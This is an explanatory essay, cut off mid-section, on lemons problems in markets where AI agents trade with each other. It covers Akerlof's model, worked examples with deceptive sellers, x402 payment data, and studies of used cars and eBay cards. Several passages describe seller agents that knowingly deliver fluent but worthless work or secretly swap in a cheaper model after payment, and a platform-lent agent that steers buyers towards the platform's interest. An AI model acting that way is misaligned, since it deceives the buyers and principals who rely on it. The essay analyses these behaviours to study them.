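# Lemons problems in marketplaces where AI agents trade with one another

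## Trade between AI agents and the problem of hidden quality

A lemons problem is a market failure that can arise when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Buyers who cannot tell good from bad offer a price based on average quality, and some sellers of better goods leave because that price is too low. The economist George Akerlof modelled this process in 1970 using used cars. Sellers can have the same advantage over buyers when AI agents do the trading. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to plan the renewal of forty supplier contracts. In a public directory, the agent finds another agent that promises accurate summaries of contract clauses at five cents each. It pays and receives a page of fluent text within seconds, but one summary gives the notice period for cancellation as thirty days when the contract requires ninety. The planning agent builds its schedule on that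 summary, and the company misses the deadline.

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as autonomous systems that perceive, reason and act on behalf of human principals. A principal is the person or firm for whom an agent buys or sells. In the trade above, the principals are the company with the contracts and whoever runs the summarizing service. The planning agent is the buyer agent, and the summarizing agent is the seller agent. A listing is the text and price by which a seller offers its service, and a registry is a public directory of listings where agents can find and call one another. Hidden quality is quality that the seller knows and the buyer cannot see before paying. The firm behind the summaries knows which model it runs and how often customers have complained. The planning agent has only the listing, so it cannot tell a weak seller from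 a deceptive one, meaning a seller that knowingly offers poor goods as good.

### When a buyer can judge

The harm from hidden quality depends on when the buyer discovers it. Buyers can inspect some goods before purchase, such as a laptop with a stated processor and memory. They learn the quality of other goods by using them. An agent that buys code, for example, can run it against its own tests and know within minutes whether it works. The contract summary is a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. To learn whether the summary is right, the planning agent would have to do the close reading it paid to avoid, or pay a second agent whose quality is equally hidden. Either check easily costs more than the summary did at five cents a clause.

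Delegation also changes the class of some goods. A person who buys an uncomfortable chair finds out by sitting in it, but an agent that buys the chair finds out only if its principal tells it.

Economists distinguish two problems caused by hidden information. Adverse selection occurs when hidden quality drives out good sellers and leaves a worse mix in the market, as when cheap agents with models too weak for legal text undercut and displace careful ones. Moral hazard is the temptation for a seller to deliver less than it agreed to once the deal is made. For example, a seller that owns a strong model might take the payment and then run a cheaper model to save on computing.

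Most frauds involve both adverse selection and moral hazard. A deceptive seller can enter the market because buyers cannot see what kind of seller it is, and it then profits by withholding what the listing promised. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Testing models before listing can keep out weak ones, but it doesn't stop a seller from swapping the model after it passes. Withholding payment until delivery discourages the swap only if someone can recognize poor work on arrival, which the buyer of a credence good cannot do.

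### What agents buy and sell today

Little of what is called agentic commerce in late 2026 is trade between agents. Most of the money moves through shopping agents, which buy from shops run by people on behalf of a consumer or firm. Konrad (2026) reported in *Data* that about 200 agents, including Grok Bot and Meta's Muse, use Link, the digital wallet of the payment company Stripe. Meta told investors in October that shopping was the most common use of Muse and that purchases averaged over $200, according to Birch (2026) in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*.

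Spending by AI agents is still tiny compared with ordinary retail. Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday 2026. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, compares this with the $40 billion in total payments that Stripe handled over the same period in 2025, a ratio of one to two thousand. But agent orders are growing quickly. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which uses data from the fraud-prevention company's merchant network, reports that agent orders that week were 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. The multiple is large partly because the base was very small, and Forter has an interest in reporting growth because it sells services to merchants who want to prepare for agents.

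Shopping agents fail mostly for reasons other than hidden quality. The card network Visa sent 22 agents on 15 trips each to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion, according to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026). Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or failed to ask, for instance, whether the television had to work with games. These failures are between an agent and its own principal, the shopper. The seller is usually an established retailer, whose reputation, returns policy and card refunds protect the principal much as they protect any other customer. Wahba also reports that only 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them.

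Tools and data services come closer to the contract example. An agent calls a service in the middle of a task and pays per call, often through x402, a protocol that builds a small cryptocurrency payment into a web request. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cites a count by the analysis firm Chainalysis that agents and other software had made more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain started by the crypto exchange Coinbase, by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 by the middle of 2025. More than 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents. The agents can buy fresh web data, answers from a more capable model, or a check of software code for security flaws. A code check is a clear example of a credence good, because a clean result looks the same whether the tool examined the code thoroughly or barely at all.

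The count of 138 million is a poor guide to real trade, however. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026. They identified each payment's signer and recipient, and traced where the wallets' money came from, to see whether the payment reached anyone outside a group of linked wallets. In 21% of cases it provably did not, because the wallet had paid itself or the money ran in a closed loop. Another 64% of payments stayed within a cluster of wallets that mostly shared a funder. Only the remaining 15% reached a party that the researchers could not connect to the payer. In one cluster, a funder supplied 337 wallets with identical sums of $40 or $50, the wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single hub, and 98% of what the hub received went back to the funder. Ling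 and colleagues acknowledge that some clusters may be the internal books of a platform with real customers.

Faking volume costs almost nothing, because an intermediary pays the blockchain's fee. About $356,000 in such fees would reproduce the entire count.

Ling and colleagues put the value of independent trade between $187,861, the sum that demonstrably reached a service they could name, and $20.3 million, everything they could not prove fictitious. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a study by the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, reaches a similarly low floor by a different method. Hodge began with $52.7 million in x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. Hodge then tested which payers behaved like agents rather than scheduled scripts. A strict test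 attributed 0.6% of the remaining value to agents, or roughly $154,000, and a permissive one 7.5%, or roughly $1.9 million. Both tests treat varied prices as a sign of an agent, so they miss any agent that repeatedly pays one service the same amount. Hodge puts the current flow at about $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

Even these figures describe only the buying side. They count as a seller any web address that returns something at a posted price, and the payment record doesn't show whether an AI agent operates it.

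A buyer agent that searches Coinbase's catalog, where sellers list x402 services for agents to discover, finds many near-copies, many dead addresses, and few sellers with enough history to judge. In June 2026, Ling and colleagues found 25,163 listings in the catalog that offered payment on Base. Two template generators had produced 77% of them. The listings led to 811 distinct payees, of whom 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned $10 or more. Among those with any income, the median was $3.96, or about forty sales at ten cents a call. Of the 910 web hosts behind the listings, 474 still answered with a live request for payment.

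The payments also did not follow the pattern of a marketplace, in which sellers share customers and buy from one another. Money went from payers to a hub and stopped there, and the typical pair of large hubs had no payers in common. Ling and colleagues point out that an honest business that charges per call could produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone does not prove fakery. It does mean that a seller's reputation with one group of buyers has few ways to reach another.

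Markets with AI agents on both sides mostly do not exist yet. In *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce*, Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues (2026) observe that companies have begun to use their own agents to deal with customers, which they see as the "early foundations of agent-to-agent exchange". Birch expects a growing share of agent activity to take place between businesses, with procurement agents reordering stock and finance agents paying invoices. Birch adds that identity checks will have to run both ways, since a buyer's agent must decide which merchants are real. For now, researchers study how two-sided agent markets behave mainly by building experimental ones.

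### Two expectations

Two works from 2025 set out the main forecasts of what such markets will be like at scale. Shahidi and colleagues start with transaction costs, which are the costs of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance. People do much of this work now, and agents can do it at very low marginal cost. An agent can ask many suppliers for quotes at once, read every review, and keep several negotiations open for months, because it is limited by computing power rather than patience.

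On this view, the problem of hidden quality should shrink. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to gain ground early in markets such as used cars, insurance and legal services, because sellers in these markets know more than buyers and an agent can compare sources and spot discrepancies that would take a person hours to find. They also expect agents to be harder to sway with exaggerated sales claims. If agents then steer demand towards better offers, producers have a reason to improve what they sell, which is the opposite of the incentive in a lemons market.

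The argument is strongest where buyers can compare independent facts. A used car has an accident record and an insurance policy has published terms. A summarizing agent that appeared in a registry last week has neither, so even a diligent buyer agent will find only the listing, with nothing to check it against. Sellers can automate their efforts too. Shahidi and colleagues describe the effect on job applications: when software writes tailored letters for free, employers receive too many, and the letter no longer distinguishes a keen applicant from an indifferent one. They foresee similar congestion elsewhere, along with prices made deliberately hard to compare and single parties that pose as many (Sybil identities). They note that fake listings are already a serious problem in online retail, and expect platforms to respond with charges and other limits that make signals costly again. They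 leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

A buyer agent may also have divided loyalties. Shahidi and colleagues contrast the agent that a user brings with the "bowling-shoe" agent that a platform lends to visitors, which is convenient but may steer them towards what suits the platform. Either could prevail. Shahidi told LaMontagne, in an interview for *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, that firms and regulators are settling this now by deciding which agents get access. This matters for hidden quality because a lent agent that detects a bad listing may have little reason to act on it if the platform earns a fee on the sale.

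In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind are more worried about what will happen by default. They describe a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another, and ask whether anyone designed it and how permeable it is, meaning how easily events inside it affect the human economy. They expect a vast and permeable agent economy to form without a plan. Exploitation that would be a contained experiment in a sealed market becomes real fraud in a permeable one, and it can happen faster than people can intervene. No single actor controls how permeable the whole economy is, so changing course takes coordination. They therefore argue for building the rules early, including auctions, verifiable credentials, and reputation systems that make good standing worth more than the gain from deceit.

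One of their scenarios shows how hard that may be. A robot considering a paid job from another robot first buys information from an online agent to learn whether the price is fair, but it cannot judge that information by looking at it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a blockchain record could prove how much information the seller has traded and gathered. That record would show volume but not accuracy, and the x402 payments show how cheaply an operator can manufacture volume. The same work considers chains in which each agent relies on the next and the user sees only the final answer. Tomašev and colleagues want credit for good work to pass back along the chain. In the contract example, blame would also have to be traced back, from a missed date to a schedule to one wrong number in a five-cent summary.

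The vast economy of AI agents had not arrived by the end of 2026, so there is still time to study how dishonest sellers would affect it. Better search and constant checking may expose these sellers, or cheap listings and disposable identities may let them multiply faster than buyers learn to spot them. Does trade between agents shrink or stop as deceptive sellers enter, and what prevents this?

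## How hidden quality can shrink or close a market

Deceptive sellers may close a market, shrink it, or profit from it without doing either. The outcome depends on a few quantities, such as the cost of good work and the share of bad work that buyers catch. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that a market can fail even if no seller lies.

### Akerlof's result

Suppose the quality of a good, q, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A seller values its good at q and will accept no less. A buyer values the same good at 1.5q. If both sides could see quality, every good would be sold, because buyers value each good more than sellers do.

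If buyers cannot see quality, they cannot tell one good from another, and all goods sell at a single price p. No such price works:

1. At price p, only owners who value their goods at p or less will sell. The goods on offer therefore range in quality from 0 to p.
2. Their average quality is p/2.
3. A buyer values a good of average quality at 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p.
4. Since 0.75p is less than p, buyers refuse to pay the price, whatever it is.

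Buyers won't pay a price above 1 either. Every good would be for sale at that price, but their average quality would be 0.5, which is worth only 0.75 to a buyer.

This process, called unravelling, can be pictured as a series of rounds. Buyers first expect an average quality of 0.5 and offer 0.75. Owners of goods above 0.75 withdraw, which lowers the average to 0.375 and the next offer to about 0.56. As more owners withdraw, each round cuts the offer by another quarter, so the tenth offer is below 0.06. Akerlof's argument doesn't depend on these rounds, because buyers who foresee them will not bid in the first place. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies the same reasoning to registries of AI agents.

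Hidden quality eliminates all the value that trade would have added, which would average 0.25 per good if buyers could see quality. In Akerlof's version, quality ranges from 0 to 2, so the loss is half a unit per car.

The collapse depends on the multiplier of 1.5, however. If buyers instead value a good at k times its value to the seller, they will pay up to k × p/2, which covers the price only if k is at least 2. Below 2, even at 1.9, all trade stops. At exactly 2, buyers break even at any price up to 1. Above 2, even at 2.1, a price of 1 brings every good to market and still leaves buyers better off.

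Keeping out the worst sellers can restore trade in much better goods. If k is again 1.5 but quality runs from 0.2 to 1 instead of from 0, average quality at price p is (0.2 + p)/2, and buyers will pay 0.15 + 0.75p. That covers the price as long as p is no higher than 0.6. Competition among buyers pushes the price up to 0.6, and half of the goods trade, with an average quality of 0.4, compared with 0.6 across all goods. If the lowest quality were one third, buyers would pay enough for every good to trade.

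Akerlof also assumes that buyers judge average quality correctly. If they overestimate it, they keep overpaying and the market stays open.

### Adding deceptive sellers

The owners in this model only keep or sell what they have. Akerlof also argued that people who pass off bad goods as good can drive out honest business in the same way. For example, suppose a careful contract review costs a seller agent $6 to produce and is worth $10 to the buyer. A deceptive seller instead returns fluent text that costs nothing to produce and is worth nothing.

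Let h be the share of accepted offers that come from honest sellers. A buyer can expect 10h dollars of value from a purchase and will pay no more than that. Honest sellers need at least $6, so they stay only while

10h ≥ 6, or h ≥ 0.6.

If buyers accept every listing, the market fails once more than 40% of listings are deceptive.

Now suppose that buyers reject 90% of bad listings and no good ones. If d is the deceptive share of all listings, buyers accept all of the honest share, 1 − d, and a tenth of the deceptive share, 0.1d. The honest share of what they accept must still be at least 60%:

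(1 − d) / (1 − d + 0.1d) ≥ 0.6

1 − d ≥ 0.6 − 0.54d

0.4 ≥ 0.46d

d ≤ 0.87

The market survives until about 87% of listings are deceptive. The limit for other rates of detection follows from the same algebra:

| Share of bad listings that buyers accept | Most bad listings per honest one | Largest deceptive share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.67 | 40% |
| 50% | 1.33 | 57% |
| 10% | 6.7 | 87% |
| 1% | 67 | 98.5% |

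Halving the share of bad listings that get past buyers' screening doubles the number of bad listings that each honest one can offset. A market can therefore work for buyers who choose well even when bad listings far outnumber honest ones.

These limits are generous because they assume that buyers will trade for no gain, that their checks are free, and that a bad review is worthless but does no further harm. If a wrong notice period costs the buyer another $10, the honest share of purchases must reach 80%, and the limit on deceptive listings falls from 87% to 71%. If overcautious buyers instead reject half of the good listings along with 90% of the bad ones, the limit falls from 87% to 77%.

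Checks also cost money. If a buyer spends s dollars examining each listing, the limit becomes (4 − s)/4.6. A check that costs 20 cents lowers the limit to 83%, and one that costs a dollar lowers it to 65%. Once a check costs more than $2.16, the market fails sooner with checks than without them. The effect depends on the check's cost relative to the price, so for a service that sells for six cents the threshold is about two cents.

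### How many deceptive sellers arrive

So far we have treated the share of deceptive sellers as fixed, but these sellers choose whether to enter. They keep entering until the expected revenue from one more listing equals its cost, which includes any fee, the account behind the listing, and whatever makes the listing look convincing. If a new listing costs 50 cents and a sale brings in $6, a deceptive seller breaks even when one listing in twelve makes a sale.

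Suppose a marketplace has 100 honest sellers with one listing each, buyers view 1,000 randomly chosen listings a day, and the operator removes each deceptive listing after one day. Honest listings last for months, so their cost per sale is negligible. If there are B deceptive listings, each listing gets 1,000/(100 + B) views a day on average. One in ten views of a deceptive listing leads to a $6 sale, so its expected revenue is 600/(100 + B) dollars.

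At a cost of $1 per listing, deceptive sellers enter until they have 500 listings, or 83% of the total, and the market survives. At 50 cents, they enter until they have 1,100 listings, or 92%, which is too many for the market to survive. The market survives only if the cost per listing is above about 78 cents.

Below that line, the market can shrink without closing. As purchases turn out badly, some buyers leave, so each deceptive listing earns less and fewer cheats find it worthwhile to enter. If a listing costs 50 cents, the market could settle at about 640 looks a day instead of 1,000. The remaining buyers would pay $6 each time and get good work six times in ten, which is just enough to cover what they spend. If buyers leave faster than cheats do, trade stops.

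Better detection reduces what each deceptive listing earns and raises the number of such listings the market can bear. If buyers accept 5% of bad listings instead of 10%, the listing cost needed to keep the market at full size falls from 78 cents to 21 cents.

### What AI agents change

Software reduces the work of creating a listing. A language model writes a convincing description in seconds, and a script can open accounts and publish thousands of variations, like the near-copies that Ling and colleagues found in Coinbase's catalog. This also helps honest newcomers, but it helps sellers who abandon each listing after a day more than those who keep the same listing for years, so it pushes towards more deception.

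Agents that buy hundreds of small services a day give a deceptive listing more chances of a sale. In the example, if buyers examine twice as many listings while the number of honest sellers stays at 100, the listing cost needed to keep the market at full size doubles from 78 cents to $1.57. If the number of honest sellers also doubles, the cost stays at 78 cents. But if buyers can recognize a seller they have used before, more purchases also give them more experience of each seller and give honest sellers more future business to lose.

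Checking becomes cheaper for goods that an agent can inspect or test, which favours honest sellers, but much less so for credence goods such as contract summaries. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give three reasons why one agent struggles to verify another's work. The supervising agent has not seen everything the other agent read, it cannot interpret the other model's internal parameters, and it usually sees an explanation written afterwards instead of the reasoning that produced the answer. They discuss a supervisor delegating to subordinate agents, but a buyer in an open market has even less access. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, similarly argue that deals between agents may become cheap to make, but that judging the results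 will require measurement systems that have yet to be built. Both works argue from theory and do not measure these costs.

AI also changes the cost of honest work. If a careful review costs $2 to produce instead of $6, and is still worth $10, honest sellers can stay in the market even when only 20% of accepted offers are honest. If buyers catch 90% of deceptive listings, trade would then survive until about 98% of listings were deceptive.

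But cheaper work also gives the buyer an alternative to trade. Suppose that honest sellers again need $6, and that the buyer agent can do the review itself for $7, for a gain of $3. It will buy only if its expected gain from buying, 10h − 6, is at least $3, so h, the honest share of accepted offers, must reach 90%. The limit on deceptive listings falls from 87% to 53%. If the market closes for this reason, the loss is small, because buying honest work would have saved only a dollar. The serious losses occur in services that a buyer agent cannot do well itself, such as those that need private data or a specialized model.

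### Four ways a market can suffer

When a market closes, nobody trades. In the contract-review example, each missing trade loses $4 of value, the difference between what good work costs and what it is worth. Nobody is cheated, so a count of fraud complaints would make a closed market look healthy. Akerlof argued that the cost of dishonesty in general includes the honest business that never takes place, as well as the money cheats take. Some experimental markets between AI agents have come close to closing, notably the single-round markets in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), where trade broke down when sellers had no liability for bad service.

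When a market shrinks rather than closes, buyers may become choosier or visit less often until the remaining deals are worth making. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), a simulated used-car market, bids by buyer agents fell from about ten to six per step as the number of deceptive sellers rose from three to nine out of twelve. Each lost trade in good work again wastes $4, but an observer can measure the total only by estimating how much trade there would have been otherwise.

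Quality can also fall while the number of trades stays the same. An honest seller that earns no more than a careless one has a reason to switch to a cheaper model or skip a final check. If buyers expect this and pay less, they aren't overcharged on average, but those who would gladly pay for careful work lose out because they can no longer find it. Markets often shrink and lose quality at the same time, as in the version of Akerlof's example where quality starts at 0.2.

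The mildest outcome for the economy as a whole is a transfer from buyers to cheats. Suppose buyers make ten purchases at $6 each, eight of them from honest sellers. They pay $60 for work worth $80 and gain $20, while the cheats collect $12. The total gain is $32, the same as the eight honest trades would have produced alone, so the fraud has only moved $12 from buyers to cheats. But new cheats keep arriving until they spend as much on listings as they take from buyers. The marketplace ends up with the $12 if they spend it on fees, but the money is wasted if it goes on computing and fake accounts.

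Buyers' beliefs help determine whether hidden quality closes a market or transfers money from buyers to dishonest sellers. Wary buyers stop paying when they expect too many cheats, and honest sellers lose their income. Credulous buyers keep paying, which keeps both honest and dishonest sellers in business, so heavy trading is weak evidence that a market is healthy.

### Tests in markets for trucks, cars and insurance

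Bond's *A Direct Test of the 'Lemons' Model* (1982) tested for Akerlof's effect in used pickup trucks. If owners keep their good trucks and sell the bad ones, trucks bought used should need more repairs than trucks still with their original owners. Bond compared major engine repairs in the two groups, using data that *Lemons In The Used Car Market* traces to a truck survey in the US Census of Transportation. After allowing for age and mileage, he found no significant difference. According to Lacko's *Product Quality and Information in the Used Car Market* (1986), a staff report for the US Federal Trade Commission, Bond attributed this result to reputation and other market forces.

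Pratt and Hoffer (1984), in *Test of the Lemons Model*, disagreed. As Lacko recounts, they combined four kinds of repair into one cost-weighted measure, compared trucks bought used in the past year with all others, and found that the recently bought trucks needed more repairs. But they had not allowed for age or mileage, and when Bond repeated their test, he found a difference only among trucks more than ten years old.

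Lacko noted that none of these tests could separate two reasons why bad trucks may fail to drive out good ones. Reputation may keep sellers honest, or sellers may know no more about their trucks than buyers do. Lacko therefore used a telephone survey of recent buyers and sellers to compare cars bought from strangers through newspaper advertisements with cars bought from friends and relatives, who have reason to be honest. Among cars up to seven years old, quality did not differ significantly between the two sources, and prices did not reflect mechanical condition for cars from either source. Lacko concluded that sellers of these cars were roughly as uncertain about quality as buyers were.

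Among cars eight to fifteen years old, buyers had needed repairs on 62% of those bought through advertisements, compared with 37% of those bought from friends and relatives, and had spent an average of $265 on repairs instead of $80. The groups were small, at 58 and 115 purchases, but the pattern fits the theory, since an owner learns a car's faults over years of driving. An AI seller agent with a long record of complaints resembles the owner of an old car, while a new agent may have little more information about its own reliability than its first customer has.

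Emons and Sheldon (2002), in *The Market for Used Cars*, found a similar result using official inspections rather than buyers' memories. They studied 5,333 safety inspections of 1985 cars in the Swiss canton of Basel-City. After adjusting for mileage and engine type, a car sold privately was 27% more likely to have a defect than a randomly chosen car, and a car sold by a dealer was 10% less likely. They suggest that dealers find and repair faults before the inspection. Only 165 of the inspections involved private sales, and Emons and Sheldon judged that the lemons problem was not widespread.

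Genesove (1993), in *Adverse Selection in the Wholesale Used Car Market*, looked for a lemons problem using prices instead of repairs. Dealers who also sell new cars send a larger share of their trade-ins to wholesale auctions, so they are less likely to be selling only their worst ones there. Buyers who understand this should pay more for these dealers' cars, and Emons and Sheldon report that Genesove found evidence that they do.

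None of these studies shows a car market closing. Blundell, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Durables and lemons*, explain why, using a model fitted to Danish registers of cars, incomes and wealth from 1992 to 2009. They estimate that a household selling an average car after one year loses 12% of the original price because dealers cannot see its quality, on top of 19% for ordinary depreciation. The penalty for hidden quality falls to 6% for a car sold after two years. The market stays open partly because some households lose income and have to sell good cars to raise cash, which raises the average quality of the cars for sale and supports the price. When they made incomes in the model less predictable, the penalty shrank.

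In one model of the used-car market, 9.1% of people buy a used car in a given year, and 27.6% would if everyone could see quality. The second figure is probably too high, because that version of the model leaves out all other costs of changing cars, and four in five owners in it sell within a year. The finding that hidden quality reduces trade is easier to trust than the estimate of how much. In the same comparison, owners of bad cars get more than their cars are worth when quality is hidden, and owners of good cars get less.

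Insurance provides clearer cases of markets closing, although here the buyer has the private information, because people know more about their own health than an insurer does. Harvard began contributing the same amount to every employee health plan, so staff who chose a more generous plan paid the full extra cost. Cutler and Zeckhauser (1997) report in *Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* that the most generous plan disappeared within three years.

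Hendren (2013), in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, studied people to whom insurers refuse to sell long-term care, disability or life insurance at any price, and found that they had enough private knowledge of their own risks to explain the complete absence of trade. Under Hendren's condition, the market unravels when people will pay less for a little insurance than it costs to cover everyone at equal or higher risk. This is the insurance counterpart of k < 2 in Akerlof's example. The evidence from cars is limited because studies of completed sales can only examine markets that have survived.

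### Institutions that keep trade going

Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, chains and licences as institutions that counter hidden quality. A guarantee moves the risk from the buyer to the seller. In the contract-review example, a dependable refund would take away the $6 that a cheat earns from each sale. Lacko adds that a guarantee needs either outside enforcement or a seller with a reputation to protect. In Lacko's survey, warranties did not distinguish better cars from worse ones.

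Brand names let a disappointed buyer retaliate by refusing to buy again, and a company that puts an old name on a new product risks the sales of its other products under that name. Chains give travellers the same protection. Akerlof observed that chain restaurants cluster along highways between cities, where few customers are local. Their hamburgers are better than the average local restaurant's, but residents can usually find a place they prefer. A buyer agent that meets thousands of unfamiliar sellers is in the same position as a traveller.

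Licences and diplomas certify a minimum level of skill before any sale. They can raise the lowest quality on offer. In Akerlof's example, raising it from 0 to 0.2 was enough to restore some trade. They can also make it harder for a cheat to enter the market, if the certifier does real checks.

In Akerlof's account, a merchant who can recognize good products and guarantee them may earn up to the full difference between what buyers will pay and what sellers will accept. Local lenders benefit similarly from knowing their borrowers. Akerlof noted that village moneylenders in India charged 15% to 50% interest while large city banks charged 6% to 10%. An outsider who tried to profit from the gap would attract the borrowers local lenders knew to avoid.

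Institutions that buyers trust can become powerful. Akerlof warned that they tend to be large, and that firms with a scarce reputation for honesty can charge a monopoly price for it. His example was India's managing agencies, merchant firms whose reputation drew investors to new ventures. In the early 1960s these agencies controlled about two thirds of the assets of the country's public limited companies.

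## What happened in earlier online markets between strangers

Early online markets lacked most of the institutions that Akerlof credited with keeping sellers honest. A buyer on eBay in 2001 usually paid a stranger before seeing the goods, and the seller often had no shop, brand or licence to lose. These markets provide the closest record of how people trade when quality is hidden and new identities are easy to create.

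Official figures conflict on how often sellers cheated. Gavish and Tucci (2008), in *Reducing Internet Auction Fraud*, report that major auction sites put fraud at about one auction in 10,000. Yet complaints about auctions to the US Federal Trade Commission rose from 106 in 1997 to around 24,000 in 2007. According to the Australian Institute of Criminology, auction fraud made up 45% of the internet crime cases referred to US police in 2006, although complaints were few compared with the volume of trade. Complaints also miss fraud that buyers don't notice or don't report, so a better way to measure fraud is to buy the goods and examine them.

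### Baseball cards on eBay

Jin and Kato (2005) studied online sales of baseball cards in *Price, Quality and Reputation*. Collectors rate a card's condition on a ten-point scale, and small differences in grade can change the price a great deal. In July 2001, a price guide valued one Ken Griffey Jr. card at $60 in grade 8, $150 in grade 9 and $1,200 in grade 10. Wear on the corners or surface is hard to see even in person, and a blurry scan hides it. Professional grading companies charged $6 to $20 to inspect a card, grade it and seal it in a case. Online buyers of ungraded cards had to rely on the seller's description.

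Jin and Kato first watched 1,124 eBay auctions of five cards over seven months in 2001. Sellers stated a grade for 201 of the ungraded cards, and claimed 9 or higher for 148 of those. Other things being equal, buyers paid 33% more for cards with a claimed grade of 9 than for cards with lower claims, and 51% more for cards with a claimed grade of 10.

The prices gave buyers a reason to doubt sellers' claims. In May 2001, an ungraded Griffey card advertised as a 10 sold for about $94 on average, while a certified 10 sold for about $1,450. A seller who believed the card was a 10 could have spent $20 on grading and earned over $1,300 more.

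The researchers then became buyers. Each week from December 2001 to March 2002, they bid on cards with the strongest claims available and on cards with middling claims, and they sent what arrived to a grading company. Their main results cover 100 purchases:

| | Strongest claims | Middling claims |
|---|---|---|
| Cards bought | 53 | 47 |
| Average grade claimed | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| Never arrived | 3 | 1 |
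| Counterfeit | 6 | 1 |
| Average grade of genuine cards | 7.3 | 7.4 |

Sellers in the first group had claimed a 9 or 10 for 47 of their 53 cards, but only one card received a 9 and none received a 10. Genuine cards were about equally good in both groups, but 17% of purchases in the first group were fraudulent, compared with 4% in the second.

Bold claims were more common in this sample than in the market. Jin and Kato estimate a fraud rate of about 3% for all online trade in these cards, assuming that graded cards carry no risk. That is still 300 times the auction sites' figure, but it covers only one category of goods, whose quality is unusually hard to judge.

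The ungraded trade survived because some buyers were too optimistic. Jin and Kato found a 39% risk of fraud for the Griffey card. A buyer who knew this risk would have broken even on cards advertised as 10s only if about 31% of the genuine cards were 9s and 2% were 10s. About 81% of auctions ended in a sale, whether the card was graded or not. Hidden quality mostly transferred money from credulous buyers to sellers.

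Experienced buyers seem to have learned to avoid these cards. The average winner of a graded card had an eBay score of 222, roughly the number of trading partners who had left positive feedback. The average winner of an ungraded card advertised as a 10 had a score of 81. Experienced sellers also made fewer bold claims, probably because they had future sales to protect. One seller who never delivered had first completed seven honest sales, then waited more than three weeks until eBay no longer showed what had been sold. The seller then listed 27 auctions within a week, cheated on 25 and abandoned the account.

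Good cards left the ungraded online trade, as Akerlof's model predicts, but they sold elsewhere. Jin and Kato (2006), in *Dividing Online and Offline*, also bought ungraded cards from shops, where customers can examine them with a magnifying glass. These were on average at least a quarter of a grade better than the ungraded cards bought online. Sellers sent the best cards to grading companies and then sold them online, where graded cards made up about two thirds of the listings in the study. That left the worst acceptable cards in the ungraded online trade.

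Of the markets described here, this part of eBay came closest to being ruined by low quality, but sales there continued. Card shops and card shows declined after online trading arrived, probably because it made finding a buyer or a particular card much easier. Low quality is an unlikely reason, because the shops had the better ungraded cards.

### Used cars on eBay Motors

eBay's car site sold about 36,000 vehicles a month in the 2000s, even though a used car is a riskier purchase than a baseball card. Three quarters went to buyers in another state, who typically could not see the car before bidding. Lewis (2009), in *Asymmetric Information, Adverse Selection and Online Disclosure*, argues that the photographs and text in listings helped keep this market open because they committed the seller to deliver the car shown, and the buyer could check whether the seller had done so.

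Lewis illustrates the value of such promises with three equally common types of car. A good one is worth $2,500 to buyers and $2,000 to its owner, a middling one $1,800 and $1,500, and a lemon $1,100 and $1,000. If owners cannot prove quality, this market unravels as in Akerlof's model, and only lemons sell.

Every car sells if proof is free. When proof costs $400, the owner of a good car can still sell it for $2,500 and come out ahead with $2,100. The owner of a middling car would keep only $1,400, so that car stays off the market until proof costs less than $300. Cheaper proof therefore brings back middling cars as well as good ones.

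To test this idea, Lewis studied 82,538 auctions of 18 vehicle models. Sellers posted 17 photographs on average. A car listed with ten photographs sold for about 1.75% more than one with nine, or roughly $190 on an average car. Cars whose descriptions mentioned something broken sold for about 14% less, and those whose descriptions mentioned receipts sold for about 13% more. Part of this pattern arises because owners of better cars have more to show.

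Lewis looked at car dealers who switched to software that made listings easier to produce. After switching, they posted about ten more photographs per listing. The extra photographs raised prices but, in the main estimate, had no clear effect on the share of cars sold.

Buyers could rely on the photographs because sellers had little to gain by lying. Most buyers collected the car in person and could compare it with the listing before paying. A material misrepresentation was fraud, and eBay kept the listing page for at least 20 days as evidence. Card buyers, by contrast, paid before the card arrived in the mail.

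Lewis did not measure how often sellers lied. Vehicle history reports for 100 Honda Accords with winning bids showed that 85 changed owners within a couple of months. The other 15 sales may have failed for reasons unrelated to fraud. Lewis also cites a study by Adams, Hosken and Newberry that found little evidence of adverse selection in used Corvettes on eBay.

Professional traders were more selective about which cars they bought remotely. Overby and Mitra (2014), in *Physical and Electronic Wholesale Markets*, found that wholesale buyers and sellers used the electronic market mainly for cars with little risk of adverse selection and the physical market for general trade.

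### Drug markets on the dark web

Silk Road, which opened in February 2011, let people trade without courts or legal names. It ran on Tor, a network that hides its users' internet addresses, and took payment in bitcoin. Most of its goods were illegal drugs. Buyers could not know whether a parcel would arrive or what it would contain, and they could hardly go to the police if they were cheated.

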